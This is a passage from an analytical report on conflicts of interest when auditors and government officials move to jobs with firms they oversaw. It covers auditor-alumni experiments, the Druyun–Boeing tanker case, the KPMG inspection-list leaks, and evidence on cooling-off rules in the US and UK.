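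Well-run companies may be more willing to appoint demanding directors. Even so, these companies looked better than others, when a widespread habit of protecting the old firm should have made them look worse.

### Why the archival results differ

The job a former auditor takes probably explains part of the disagreement. A CFO may earn a bonus that depends on profit, and she controls the estimates that determine that profit. A director on the audit committee has less to gain from higher profit and less control over it. Menon and Williams counted officers and directors together, so their average may hide a difference between the two.

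Seniority may also matter. All the departing auditors in Menon and Williams's study had been partners, and their former subordinates may later have audited them. Geiger, North and O'Connell included managers, who have less authority over the colleagues they leave behind. In Imhoff's survey, bankers and financial analysts doubted the independence of an audit supervisor who joined a client up to 18 months after leaving her firm. For an auditor in a junior role, their doubts ended within six months.

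The period studied is a less convincing explanation. Menon and Williams studied two years near the end of a stock-market boom, when companies were under great pressure to meet forecasts. But when Geiger and colleagues split their sample by date in the 2002 draft, accruals were about as unusual among the earlier hires as among the later ones. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made most companies wait a year before hiring from their audit team, so the people who take these jobs may also differ from those in the older studies.

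Companies choose whom to hire, and auditors choose which offers to accept. A company with something to hide has a reason to recruit a person who can help conceal it from the auditors, and an auditor with a good reputation has a reason to refuse that company. If such recruitment is more common in one sample and such refusals are more common in another, the studies will reach opposite conclusions even if former auditors behave the same way everywhere. The same problem affects other studies, listed in an overview from the Cato Institute, that associate the hiring of former auditors with manipulated earnings or fraud.

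### The same accounts and a different finance chief

Experiments can remove this problem, because the researcher randomly assigns which auditors deal with a former colleague. In *The alumni effect and professional skepticism*, Favere-Marchesi and Emby (2018) tested 140 audit managers from the four biggest firms in the United States and Canada. According to the trade publication *CFO*, the managers had about seven years' experience on average, took part online, and read the same file on an invented biotechnology company.

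The question was about goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. If the business does badly, the buyer has to reduce the goodwill in its accounts, which lowers its profit. The company's CFO wanted to leave the figure unchanged. The evidence in the file was negative enough that a reduction was a real possibility, but it was not conclusive.

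| What the managers learned about the CFO | Managers | Agreed with the CFO |
|---|---|---|
| Former partner and colleague who left their own firm two years ago | 46 | 76% |
| Former partner at another of the four firms | 48 | 48% |
| Nothing about earlier jobs | 46 | 39% |

The difference between 76 and 48 per cent is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Both CFOs had reached the same rank, so general respect for former partners does not explain it. But the former colleague had also led this client's audits, and some managers may have agreed with her because they thought she understood the business unusually well. That would still be deference, but it is more reasonable than giving way to a friend. Because the file had no correct answer, the experiment shows that managers were more inclined to agree with her but cannot show whether they made more mistakes.

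Favere-Marchesi concluded that waits of one or two years are too short and suggested that five or ten might be enough. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Every CFO in the former-colleague group had left two years earlier, so the results cannot show how quickly the effect fades.

### When familiarity makes auditors more sceptical

Familiarity can also make auditors more wary. In *The Impact of Management Alumni Affiliation and Persuasion Tactics*, Bhattacharjee and Brown (2018) asked auditors to judge a company's internal controls. They varied whether the client's manager had once worked for the auditors' own firm and whether the manager used a common persuasion tactic. The manager had the same amount of professional experience in either case, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shared firm better than the goodwill experiment does.

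When the manager used no tactic, the auditors identified more with the former colleague than with the outsider, and the former colleague had more influence over their judgment. When the manager used the tactic, the results reversed because it worked for the outsider but backfired for the former colleague, whom the auditors trusted less and questioned more. Bhattacharjee and Brown found evidence that auditors were better at recognizing the tactic as inappropriate when a former colleague used it. In a 2022 interview with the radio station KWBU, Brown said that auditors pay more careful attention in this situation.

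The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. The CFO in the goodwill case stated a view and left the managers to weigh it, much like the manager in the other experiment who used no tactic. Together, the experiments suggest that a former colleague has an advantage until she pushes too obviously. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who spent years as an auditor probably knows what would look like pushing.

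An older experiment found deference at an earlier stage of the audit. Auditors begin by setting a materiality level, the largest error they are prepared to treat as unimportant. Geiger, North and O'Connell describe work by Parlin and Bartlett (1994), in which auditors set a higher level when the client's controller (its head of accounting) had managed the previous year's audit. If auditors raise the level from $1 million to $1.5 million, an error of $1.2 million no longer needs correcting, so they don't have to argue about it with their former colleague.

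Firms also depend on staff to report colleagues who are discussing a job with a client. Kaplan and Whitecotton (2001), also cited by Geiger and colleagues, asked audit seniors whether they would report a manager who continued to audit a company while considering its job offer. The seniors generally would not, but they were more willing when reporting would do them little harm and when they felt responsible for reporting.

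### What a laboratory leaves out

In an experiment, researchers can assign former colleagues at random and vary one thing at a time, such as the use of a persuasion tactic, which company records would never show.

But the participants had never met the managers they were judging. Reading that someone had been a colleague may create a weaker bond than years of working together, or a warmer one, because real colleagues sometimes dislike or distrust each other. In a real audit, other people review the work, and a serious error can lead to a lawsuit or end a career, which might reduce deference. The client can also pressure the auditor, for instance by threatening to change firms, which might increase it.

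The alumni experiments also varied who the client's manager was, not whether the auditor might get a job with the client, so they provide evidence about deference to someone who has already left the audit firm. To test whether auditors are lenient before they leave, a researcher would have to give some auditors a realistic prospect of working for the client and compare their judgments with those of auditors who had no such prospect.

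## Job talks with a company still under one's oversight

Statistical studies can only infer why an assessor favoured a future employer, but a few assessors have explained their reasons in court. Darleen Druyun was the US Air Force's top career purchasing official from 1993 to 2002. She negotiated with Boeing over a fleet of aircraft while discussing a job there. She later admitted that her wish to work at Boeing, and the jobs it had given her relatives, had influenced her decisions.

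Druyun had unusual power over the companies she assessed. She chose the winners of large competitions, negotiated prices and settled disputes over payment. People who had worked under her said she was demanding and intimidating and questioned everything.

### From a family favour to a job offer

The fullest account of the job talks is a statement of facts published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2004). Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, accepted it as true when he pleaded guilty to helping Druyun break the law.

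In 2000, Druyun asked Sears to help find Boeing jobs for her daughter's boyfriend and then for her daughter. The boyfriend started work in September, and Boeing hired the daughter in November. By 2002, Druyun was overseeing negotiations for a lease, worth about $20 billion, of 100 tankers, which are aircraft that refuel others in flight. Boeing would convert the tankers from its 767 airliner.

On 13 August 2002, Druyun told Sears that she was thinking of retiring. He said he would like to talk about a job at the appropriate time, and she replied that she first had to finish some Air Force business with Boeing. Later that month she formally withdrew from all matters involving Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main competitor, because she was discussing a job there too, but she kept working on Boeing matters.

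Druyun's daughter then acted as a go-between. In September she sent Sears, whom she did not know personally, an encrypted email urging him to recruit her mother. In later emails she described the post her mother wanted and explained that Druyun could not talk to him right away because of the tanker lease. On 23 September she wrote that her mother was "VERY, VERY excited". The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that three days later Druyun and Boeing worked out a change to a contract for NATO's AWACS radar planes.

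Druyun and Sears met alone at Orlando airport on 17 October. She told him that she had a handshake agreement to join Lockheed. She also said that she had not withdrawn from Boeing matters, so they should not be discussing a job. They still discussed a salary, signing bonus and start date. The next day, Sears emailed other senior executives about his "non-meeting" and recommended a formal offer. Four days after that, Druyun attended a Pentagon meeting about the terms of the tanker deal and a fair price.

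In late October 2002, Druyun turned Boeing down, partly because she had done so much work on its contracts. Sears arranged to try again at a meeting on 5 November, and she did not withdraw from Boeing matters until that day. She retired ten days later, accepted Boeing's offer in December and started work on 2 January 2003.

The statement of facts describes no promise of a job in return for a better deal. Boeing's executives valued Druyun's experience and did not want Lockheed to hire her. They chose a post in missile defence because they thought it would avoid conflicts of interest in her new job, since the Air Force did not buy those systems. But the choice of post did not remove the conflict she had while she was still negotiating the tanker lease.

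### How the account changed

When newspapers questioned the hiring in the summer of 2003, Boeing asked outside lawyers to investigate. Before her interview, Druyun emailed Sears an account in which they first discussed a job on 5 November, after she had withdrawn from Boeing matters. He replied that he remembered it the same way. When the lawyers interviewed him in October, he mentioned the Orlando meeting only after they showed him his calendar and his own email about it.

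Boeing dismissed both of them in November 2003. Boeing (2004) stressed that it had then reported their conduct to prosecutors voluntarily.

Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004. GAO's *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company; L-3 Communications Integrated Systems L.P* (2005), a decision on complaints by Boeing's competitors, describes how her position changed. At first she presented her offence as more or less a technical violation, saying she had always acted in the country's best interests. Her plea agreement required a lie detector test, and after taking it she gave a very different account. In October she signed a further statement admitting that she had favoured Boeing. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004), she also admitted giving investigators false information in two interviews, one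 of them in April 2004.

She had already lied before she confessed, and she had a reason to satisfy prosecutors before her sentencing. Her confession is still strong evidence of motive, because she admitted to something worse than the offence she had first pleaded guilty to.

### The four deals she named

The table combines GAO's quotations from Druyun's statement with details from Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) and Jablonski's Air Force news report, *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*.

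| Aircraft | What Druyun did | What she said influenced her |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport, 2000 | Agreed to pay Boeing about $412 million in a dispute over a price clause | Boeing's help with a job for her daughter's boyfriend |
| C-130 transport, 2001 | Chose Boeing for an electronics upgrade worth more than $4 billion | A feeling that she owed Boeing for employing her relatives |
| NATO AWACS radar plane, 2002 | Agreed to a $100 million settlement on terms too favourable to Boeing | Her relatives' jobs and her own job talks |
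| 767 tanker, 2002 | Agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate, and gave Boeing another manufacturer's pricing data | A wish to please her future employer with a "parting gift" |

Sources give conflicting accounts of the AWACS deal. Government Executive reports that Boeing paid $100 million and that Druyun thought this too little. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reports that the price she agreed for Boeing's work was $100 million too high. The second version fits better with the statement of facts, which refers to adding $100 million to the programme.

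Most of these sums are the values of contracts or payments, not the government's losses. Druyun did not say what she should have paid for the tankers. McCain (2004) told the Senate in *Investigation Into Air Force Leasing of Boeing Aerial Refueling Tankers* that leasing them would have cost about $6 billion more than buying them. But Congress had authorized a lease before the negotiations began, so that difference does not measure the cost of her bias.

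Druyun seems to have been influenced as much by gratitude for a past favour as by hope of a future one. When she settled the C-17 dispute and chose the C-130 contractor, Boeing had already helped her relatives, but her own job talks were at least a year away. Most of the studies of assessors' careers cover only the assessor's own later job, so they would miss a job that a firm gave to an assessor's daughter.

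### What investigators found in the files

GAO checked Druyun's confession about the C-130 against the purchasing records. Four companies had bid, and a team of evaluators rated each part of their proposals. Druyun called the team to a series of briefings before the evaluators had finished.

The records show that ratings changed after Druyun questioned them. In December 2000, the team had given one part of Boeing's proposal the second-highest rating. Druyun asked what Lockheed had received and said she wasn't convinced Boeing fell short of the top rating, which it later got. After she asked whether one part of Lockheed's bid was really low-risk, the rating became "moderate", although the listed strengths and weaknesses stayed the same. She also had the team replace a warning that Boeing's approach "tends to induce problems" with a note that Boeing would work out the details after winning.

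The evaluators' first ratings serve as a benchmark, much as a second agency's rating does in research on credit analysts, but a weaker one, because the evaluators answered to Druyun and some of her criticisms may have been sound. Gordon (2005), in *Air Force Procurement*, testified for GAO that many of the changes she directed favoured Boeing, but did not say that all of them did. Her questions about the ratings do not explain all of Boeing's favourable treatment, however. After the bidders had submitted their final proposals, the Air Force reopened talks to let Boeing fix a problem with its costs, but did not raise similar problems with its competitors.

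GAO upholds a competitor's complaint if an official was biased and played a significant part in the decision, unless there is compelling evidence that the bias did no harm. The Air Force could not provide this evidence for the C-130 upgrade. The contracting officer had told evaluators to delete comments that might help a losing bidder complain, so the surviving records may be incomplete. GAO could not tell which company should have won. Boeing had already been working on the upgrade for more than three years, so GAO recommended a new competition for the installation work and a study of whether to reopen the rest.

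GAO also upheld a complaint about a small guided bomb contract that was not among the four deals Druyun named. Lockheed had seemed strong at hitting moving targets and Boeing weak. In May 2002, after a process that heavily involved Druyun, the Air Force dropped most of the requirements for moving targets. It then chose Boeing. When GAO ruled, the Air Force was preparing to add the requirements back to Boeing's contract without a competition.

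The Department of Defense's *The Druyun Study* (2005) reports a wider inquiry in the form of a look-back review, which re-checks a departed assessor's past judgments. A team of 40 people spent about two months examining 407 of the purchasing actions in which Druyun might have been involved, leaving out those already under investigation. They found eight more that needed investigation. Four involved Boeing, two Lockheed, and the other two companies with no reported connection to her career.

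These eight cases suggest that her unusual control over decisions was not in itself a sign of favouritism. POGO's *Druyun's Impact Wider Than Previously Thought* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general later found she had not properly documented the decision to give Lockheed a contract in 1999. That was careless, but there is no evidence that she hoped for a job at Lockheed then. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Audit* reports a finding about a $317 million contract for a weather satellite sensor, also one of the eight. When awarding it, she manipulated ratings in Boeing's favour at least four times, according to that finding.

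The Department of Defense had hoped to look for statistical patterns in her decisions, but found too few of any one kind. She had chosen a contractor only about 50 times. Even a complete review of a powerful official's career may therefore fail to show how far she favoured one company.

An inspector general's report also found that the Air Force had improperly awarded Boeing a $1.32 billion contract to modernize AWACS planes, according to FlightGlobal's *Architect of air refuelling deal to admit conspiracy charge*. McCain told the Senate that the inspector general had found that the Air Force let Boeing tailor the tanker specifications to its own aircraft. Congress banned the tanker lease in 2004.

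McCain did not believe that Druyun could have done so much damage alone. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2004), he and two other senators asked how one official gained so much power and why nobody had checked it. Her power also limits what other agencies can learn from the case, because an official who can overrule a team of evaluators can do a future employer much larger favours than a drug reviewer or bank examiner working in a team.

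### Penalties

A judge sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison and seven months of community confinement, and fined her $5,000. Sears faced up to five years in prison and received four months and a $250,000 fine.

Boeing agreed to pay $615 million, a $565 million civil settlement plus a $50 million penalty, and avoided criminal charges. The settlement covered both the hiring of Druyun and claims that Boeing had used thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents to win rocket-launch contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006) does not divide the money between the two, so the full sum cannot be attributed to Druyun's hiring.

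### The law on job talks and recusal

Druyun's crime was to work on Boeing matters while negotiating for a job there. Section 208 of Title 18, which bans this, applies only if the official took part "personally and substantially" in a matter and knew that the company had a financial interest in it. It also covers officials who have already arranged a job. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the official favoured the company or that the government lost money, so Druyun could plead guilty while at first insisting that she had done no harm.

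The offence to which Sears pleaded guilty covered only about six weeks, from 23 September to 5 November 2002. Section 208 would not have covered the favours Druyun did in return for her relatives' jobs, because it counts the financial interests of an official's spouse and minor children but not those of an adult daughter.

An official who wants to discuss a job can comply with the law through *recusal*, which means withdrawing from every matter that affects the possible employer. She should tell her supervisor or an ethics lawyer, and somebody else should take over the work before any talks begin. She must stay out of those matters until the talks have clearly failed or she has left the agency. The agency can grant her a waiver if the conflict is too small to affect her work.

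Federal ethics regulations require an official who receives a job approach from a company to either reject it or stop working on matters that affect the company, even before negotiations start. Offering to talk later does not count as a rejection. When Sears raised the subject in August 2002, Druyun should have said no or handed over the tanker negotiations. She instead promised to talk once the work was finished, which meant she would do that work with a Boeing job in mind.

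She had followed the procedure with Lockheed, so she evidently understood it. But withdrawing from Boeing matters in August would have meant giving up a $20 billion negotiation that she hoped to complete before she retired. Officials with the most important work give up the most when they recuse themselves, and they can also do a company the largest favours.

Recusal also depends on what the official chooses to disclose. In her email to Sears, Druyun wrote that an Air Force lawyer had reviewed Boeing's offer and found it complied with the rules. A lawyer can judge only the contacts an official reports, and nobody outside Boeing seems to have known about the Orlando meeting until the company investigated.

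### KPMG and the inspection lists

The PCAOB, the audit regulator, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year and keeps the selection secret so that firms cannot prepare. In 2015 KPMG, whose recent inspection results had been poor, hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspection official. He brought confidential material with him. In his first days at the firm, senior partners asked him which audits the PCAOB would inspect, and he told them.

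Two of Sweet's former colleagues then supplied more information while seeking jobs at KPMG. Cynthia Holder passed him confidential material before joining him at the firm. Jeffrey Wada, who had missed a promotion at the PCAOB, leaked inspection lists in 2016 and 2017, but KPMG never hired him. The 2016 list allowed KPMG staff to re-check the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the new list and reported the leak.

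Holder and Wada were useful to KPMG because they offered it information, so neither had to soften a judgment about the firm. A researcher who compared their inspection reports with their colleagues' might therefore have found nothing unusual. Section 208 did not apply to them because PCAOB staff are not federal employees.

Prosecutors instead used fraud laws, arguing that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty. In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. But in 2022 the federal appeals court hearing their cases ruled, in a case about leaks from a health agency, that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under these laws. Prosecutors conceded that the KPMG convictions could not stand, and the court overturned both. The court did not question whether the leaks had happened,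 but its ruling left the PCAOB's confidential information with less protection under criminal law than prosecutors had assumed.

KPMG had already paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

### A former SEC official and Allen Stanford

Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit through his bank in Antigua and used new customers' money to pay earlier ones. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that examiners in the agency's Fort Worth office had suspected a fraud of this kind since 1997. They raised their concerns repeatedly, but the office's enforcement staff did not fully investigate for years. The SEC sued Stanford in 2009.

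Spencer Barasch, who ran enforcement at the SEC's Fort Worth office until 2005, played a significant part in several decisions not to pursue Stanford. After leaving for a law firm, he asked the SEC's ethics office three times whether he could represent Stanford. He did some work for Stanford in 2006, until the office told him this was improper. When he asked again in 2009, he explained that lawyers were going to get rich from the case and that he hated being on the sidelines.

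In 2012, Barasch agreed to pay $50,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a claim that he had broken the rules on what former officials may do.

This is much weaker evidence of a career motive than Druyun's confession. Barasch's requests came after he had left, and nothing in the inspector general's findings shows that he was thinking of Stanford as a client when he turned the cases down. The inspector general's explanation was that senior officials in Fort Worth believed headquarters judged them by the number of cases they brought, which discouraged them from taking on a long and difficult one. An official with no interest in private practice could have made the same decisions for that reason.

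### How often it happens

The number of convictions cannot show how common such conduct is, because nobody knows what share of it investigators discover. Five convictions would mean five offenders if investigators caught everyone, but five hundred if they caught one in a hundred.

Druyun's case shows how much discovery can depend on luck. Her daughter used Boeing's email system to negotiate, Sears wrote to his colleagues about the Orlando meeting, and newspapers were already examining the tanker lease. Even then, Druyun admitted favouring Boeing only after a lie detector test. The KPMG scheme might have continued if one partner had kept quiet.

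The cases that reach court are also unlikely to be typical, because prosecutors need evidence of messages, meetings or stolen documents. An examiner who is a little more lenient with a law firm she might one day join leaves no such evidence.

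## Cooling-off rules and what happened where they were introduced

The United States has had laws meant to limit movement between government and business since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. Most current federal rules let former officials take jobs in industry but restrict what they do there. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012) describes narrow exceptions that bar procurement officials and bank examiners from some jobs altogether.

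A rule against contacting the old office limits a former assessor's influence over her former colleagues. It does less to deter favours before she leaves, because the firm she assessed can still reward her with a job. A rule against taking that job removes or at least delays the reward, but it also blocks some harmless moves.

| Rule | Whom it restricts | What it forbids | How long | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
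| 18 USC 207(a) | All staff of the federal executive branch | Contacting the government for someone else about a specific matter they worked on | For life | Prison, fines |
| 18 USC 207(c) | Senior federal staff | Contacting their old agency for someone else about any matter | 1 year | Prison, fines |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Former ministers and the most senior officials | Lobbying the government; sometimes taking up a job | Up to 2 years | None in law |
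| 12 USC 1820(k) | Senior bank examiners | Taking pay from a bank they examined | 1 year | Fine, industry ban of up to 5 years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 | Audit firms | Auditing a company whose top finance executive was recently on its audit team | 1 year | The firm may not do the audit |
| EU Audit Directive | Partners in charge of an audit | Taking a senior management or board post at the client | 1 year, or 2 at listed companies, banks and insurers | Set by each country, including fines |

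### Bans on contact

The lifetime ban in section 207 covers matters, such as a lawsuit, contract or application, in which the official personally took part. A two-year ban covers matters that were merely under her responsibility in her last year. Breaking these rules can bring a year in prison, or five if the breach was wilful. A court can also impose a civil penalty of $50,000 or the amount she was paid for the forbidden work, whichever is greater.

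The one-year ban for senior staff is wider, because it includes matters that arose after they left. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) describes how it would apply to an SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. During that year she may not write to SEC staff on behalf of a client or attend meetings with them. She may still advise the client behind the scenes, help her colleagues prepare for those meetings, and discuss SEC matters with Congress or other agencies.

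Allowing this kind of advice leaves a large gap in the rules if the worry is that a former official will use inside knowledge. But it also lets her expertise keep most of its market value, while her contacts lose some of theirs. An assessor who wants an industry job therefore still has a reason to become skilled, which is the benefit the human capital hypothesis predicts.

### Bans on taking the job

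Congress passed a cooling-off rule for bank examiners in 2004, after the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank, in Washington, went to work for Riggs. Examiners who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their last year on the job may not take pay from that bank, or from the company that controls it, for a year after they leave. They may join a different bank immediately, and the rule doesn't cover junior members of their teams. Procurement officials face a similar one-year ban if they had a leading role in awarding a company a contract worth more than $10 million.

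Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance or accounting officers worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the current audit began. The company can still hire the auditor if it changes audit firms, but the expense discourages most such hires. Because the year counts back from the start of an audit, an auditor may have to wait well over twelve months to take one of these posts without forcing a change of firm. The rule doesn't cover other jobs, so an auditor could join the client's sales department at once.

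US federal law sets no waiting period for credit rating analysts. The Dodd-Frank Act instead requires agencies to report certain moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports. An agency must report a former employee who joins an organization within five years of leaving the agency if the employee had helped to rate that organization and the agency had rated it in the year before the move. If an analyst joins the issuer or underwriter within a year of helping with a rating, the agency must also conduct a look-back review and correct the rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. EU law requires agencies to review two years of the analyst's relevant work, and bars analysts from taking a key management post at an organization they rated until six months after the rating.

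### The British system since October 2025

The UK's Business Appointment Rules date from 1975. Until October 2025, an independent committee known as ACOBA advised former ministers and senior officials on whether their new jobs complied. The committee had no power to enforce its advice. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reported that Eric Pickles, its former chair, called it "next to useless".

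The government then closed ACOBA and split its work. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards would handle former ministers and the Civil Service Commission would handle the most senior officials and special advisers. The commission would also audit how departments treat applications from lower grades.

According to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*, ministers and civil servants in the top two grades may not lobby the government for two years after leaving. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, should also wait three months before starting any outside job. An adviser can recommend a longer delay or, in exceptional cases, that a former minister decline a job. For lower grades, the Civil Service Commission's *BARs policy review* gives a period of 12 to 24 months, with departments making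 the decisions.

The Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules advice, October to December 2025* (2026) includes the case of a special adviser who left government in May 2024 and became a regulatory policy manager at Thames Water, a regulated company, in December 2025. As a condition of the appointment, the department banned her from lobbying for the company until two years after her last day in government, so the ban covered less than her first six months in the job.

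Ministers who seriously breach the rules may now have to repay their severance, worth three months' salary. But the Institute for Government points out that nobody can force them to repay it without new legislation. *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair* (Civil Service World) reports a similar doubt about whether reorganization would fix the system. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards body, recommended a public register of serious breaches and asked the government to consider sanctions, including against employers. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that the commission also feared legal enforcement might deter talented people from joining the public sector.

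Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog identifies four areas of regulation needing reform in interim report* describes an earlier, stricter British proposal to ban applicants from joining a company for two years if they had significant and direct responsibility for regulating it or awarding it contracts. Employment contracts would have made the rules enforceable against civil servants. The ban would have dealt more directly with rewards for past favours than a ban on lobbying does.

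### Federal staff who keep their pay below the threshold

Whether the one-year contact ban in section 207(c) applies depends mostly on salary. In 2021 it covered federal staff whose basic pay was at least $172,400. Kalmenovitz and colleagues reasoned that staff who wanted outside jobs would try to stay below this threshold, which would reveal their plans while they were still in government.

The researchers obtained 21.9 million yearly pay records for 2004 to 2021 and tested 166 agencies. Without the ban, the number of people at each salary should change smoothly around the threshold, apart from known clusters at the top of each pay grade. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of people at salaries further from the threshold and compared it with the actual numbers near it. A surplus just below the threshold and a shortage just above it would suggest that people were holding down their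 pay, which economists call *bunching*. They found bunching at 33 agencies, including the SEC and two federal bank regulators. When they repeated the test at a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed it.

The best check comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt from the one-year ban from 2003 until April 2014. Their salaries showed no bunching during the exemption but did afterwards. Poor performance does not explain the bunching, since people who bunched had received nearly 30 per cent more promotions over their careers than comparable colleagues. Their promotions and pay rises slowed only as they approached the threshold.

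A simple version of the model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues shows how much pay a person should be willing to give up:

Δw / w = λθτ / (r − μ)

Here Δw is the pay she gives up, w is the salary at the threshold and λ is her yearly chance of a private job offer. θ is how attractive private work is compared with her government job, and τ is the share of private work's value that the ban destroys. r is the discount rate, or how much less she values future money, and μ is the yearly growth in pay. If λ is 0.05, θ is 1.2, τ is 0.04 and r − μ is 0.06, she would give up 4 per cent of her salary, or about $6,900 at the 2021 threshold. A two-year ban would roughly double both τ and the pay she would give up to avoid the ban.

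The estimate that 49 per cent of regulators in these agencies respond to outside jobs comes from people whose pay would otherwise have been slightly above the threshold, so it may not hold for junior staff. Only 4.3 per cent of employees at the 33 agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The 7.4 per cent pay sacrifice is what the person with the most to give up was willing to lose, $6,388, as a share of the average salary at these agencies. As a share of the 2021 threshold, the same amount is less than 4 per cent.

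The results also changed a great deal within six months. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarizes a version presented in April 2023, which differs from the October draft.

| Estimate | April 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with bunching | 13 | 33 |
| Share of their staff who respond | 32% | 49% |
| Fewer regulations at these agencies | 51% | 15% |
| Change in leniency if the ban doubled | −2% | −0.5% |
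| Change in leniency if the ban ended | Almost +3% | +1.7% |

The existence of bunching is therefore more certain than its size. A 2007 law barred staff in Congress who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff also began to cluster below that level. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe research by Cain and Drutman (2014), which found that fewer covered staff became lobbyists, while demand for uncovered staff rose by an equivalent amount.

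### Enforcement and rules under the federal ban

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the end of the SEC's exemption to test whether the ban changed enforcement. They applied difference-in-differences to 609 SEC lawyers whose salaries were within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before 2014, lawyers just above and just below the threshold had similar caseloads. Afterwards, those above it brought more cases relative to those below, including more fraud cases and more cases that defendants contested.

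The researchers conclude that the ban reduced leniency by making outside jobs less valuable. But the share of these lawyers who were below the threshold rose from 64 to 94 per cent, so the two groups no longer contained the same kinds of people, and the few who remained above it may have had little interest in leaving. The result could mean that lawyers who want industry jobs bring fewer cases, even if the ban made no one stricter. That would still support the rent-seeking hypothesis, but it would be a poor argument for the ban.

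The finding by Kalmenovitz and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict deHaan and colleagues, who found that SEC lawyers bound for specialist defence firms had tougher records. DeHaan's team looked at the results of lawsuits the agency had already filed, whereas Kalmenovitz's team counted how many cases each lawyer brought. A lawyer might bring fewer cases and do better in each one.

The evidence on rule-writing is weaker. The agencies with bunching had 15 per cent fewer rules requiring paperwork than other agencies, or about nine fewer than the average of 60. Their rules also required fewer forms and less time. But the other agencies include the Social Security Administration, which needs forms from millions of people for reasons unrelated to its staff's careers. Comparing agencies that do such different work cannot show that career hopes led anyone to write lighter rules.

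Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used their model to predict the effects of other policies. A two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent and the supply of staff by 0.13 per cent, largely because people could avoid the ban by holding down their pay. Doubling the cost to a regulator of being lenient, for example through closer monitoring, would reduce leniency by 50.2 per cent and the supply of staff by 4.1 per cent.

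The 50.2 per cent figure comes mostly from an assumption about the cost of leniency. In a simplified version of the model, a regulator who chooses leniency l gains kl in future pay and bears a cost of ½γl². Her best choice is l = k/γ, so doubling γ always halves her leniency. The model also assumes that leniency raises private pay, which excludes the possibility that firms reward toughness. It gives good reason to doubt that a longer ban with a salary threshold would do much, but it cannot be used to estimate what closer monitoring would achieve or cost.

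### Utility commissioners and electricity prices

American state utility commissioners decide how much electricity companies may charge, so lenient commissioners should lead to higher prices. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that restricted officials' later jobs with prices in states that had not yet done so. They used difference-in-differences and adjusted for fuel costs, income, population and each state's existing price trend. The laws covered large groups of officials and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so states are unlikely to have passed them because of electricity prices.

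Law and Long found no clear effect in a single comparison of prices before and after the laws. When they estimated the effect for each year separately, they found that industrial customers paid about 5, 7, 6 and 9 per cent less in the first four years. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Prices for households and commercial customers showed no clear change at any point.

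Even the temporary fall is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Industrial prices in the same states were already an estimated 3 to 4 per cent lower in each of the five years before the law, although those gaps could be due to chance. Compared with the year before the law, prices were less than 1 percentage point lower in the first year and about 5 points lower in the fourth.

Law and Long suggest that commissioners eventually had to let companies recover rising costs, or that the companies found other ways to influence them, such as campaign contributions. Industrial customers might also have gained influence, since the laws may not have stopped commissioners from going to work for them. Setting a lower price isn't always the better decision, since in Salant's model it can discourage investment.

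The laws were also fairly mild. Law and Long traced 97 of the 129 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. About two-thirds had been subject to some restriction, but only 11 per cent had been forbidden to work for the utilities they regulated. The price results therefore mostly concern rules weaker than such a ban.

In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners barred by state law from working on their old cases after leaving served about 3.2 years less than others, a large gap when the average was 6.6 years. These commissioners were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. The study covered only 97 people and did not compare the same state before and after a change in its law, so other differences between states could explain much of both gaps. Law and Long also found that commissioners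 in states with these laws had less expertise.

### Auditors before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

The one-year rule for auditors is harder to evaluate. It applied to listed companies across the country at almost the same time, so there was no similar group without the rule to compare them with. The same law created the PCAOB, made executives certify their accounts and limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to clients. Better accounts after 2002 could be due to any of these changes.

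Much of the evidence, including the studies by Menon and Williams and by Geiger, Lennox and North, also predates the rule. It can help show whether there was a problem, but not whether a one-year wait solved it.

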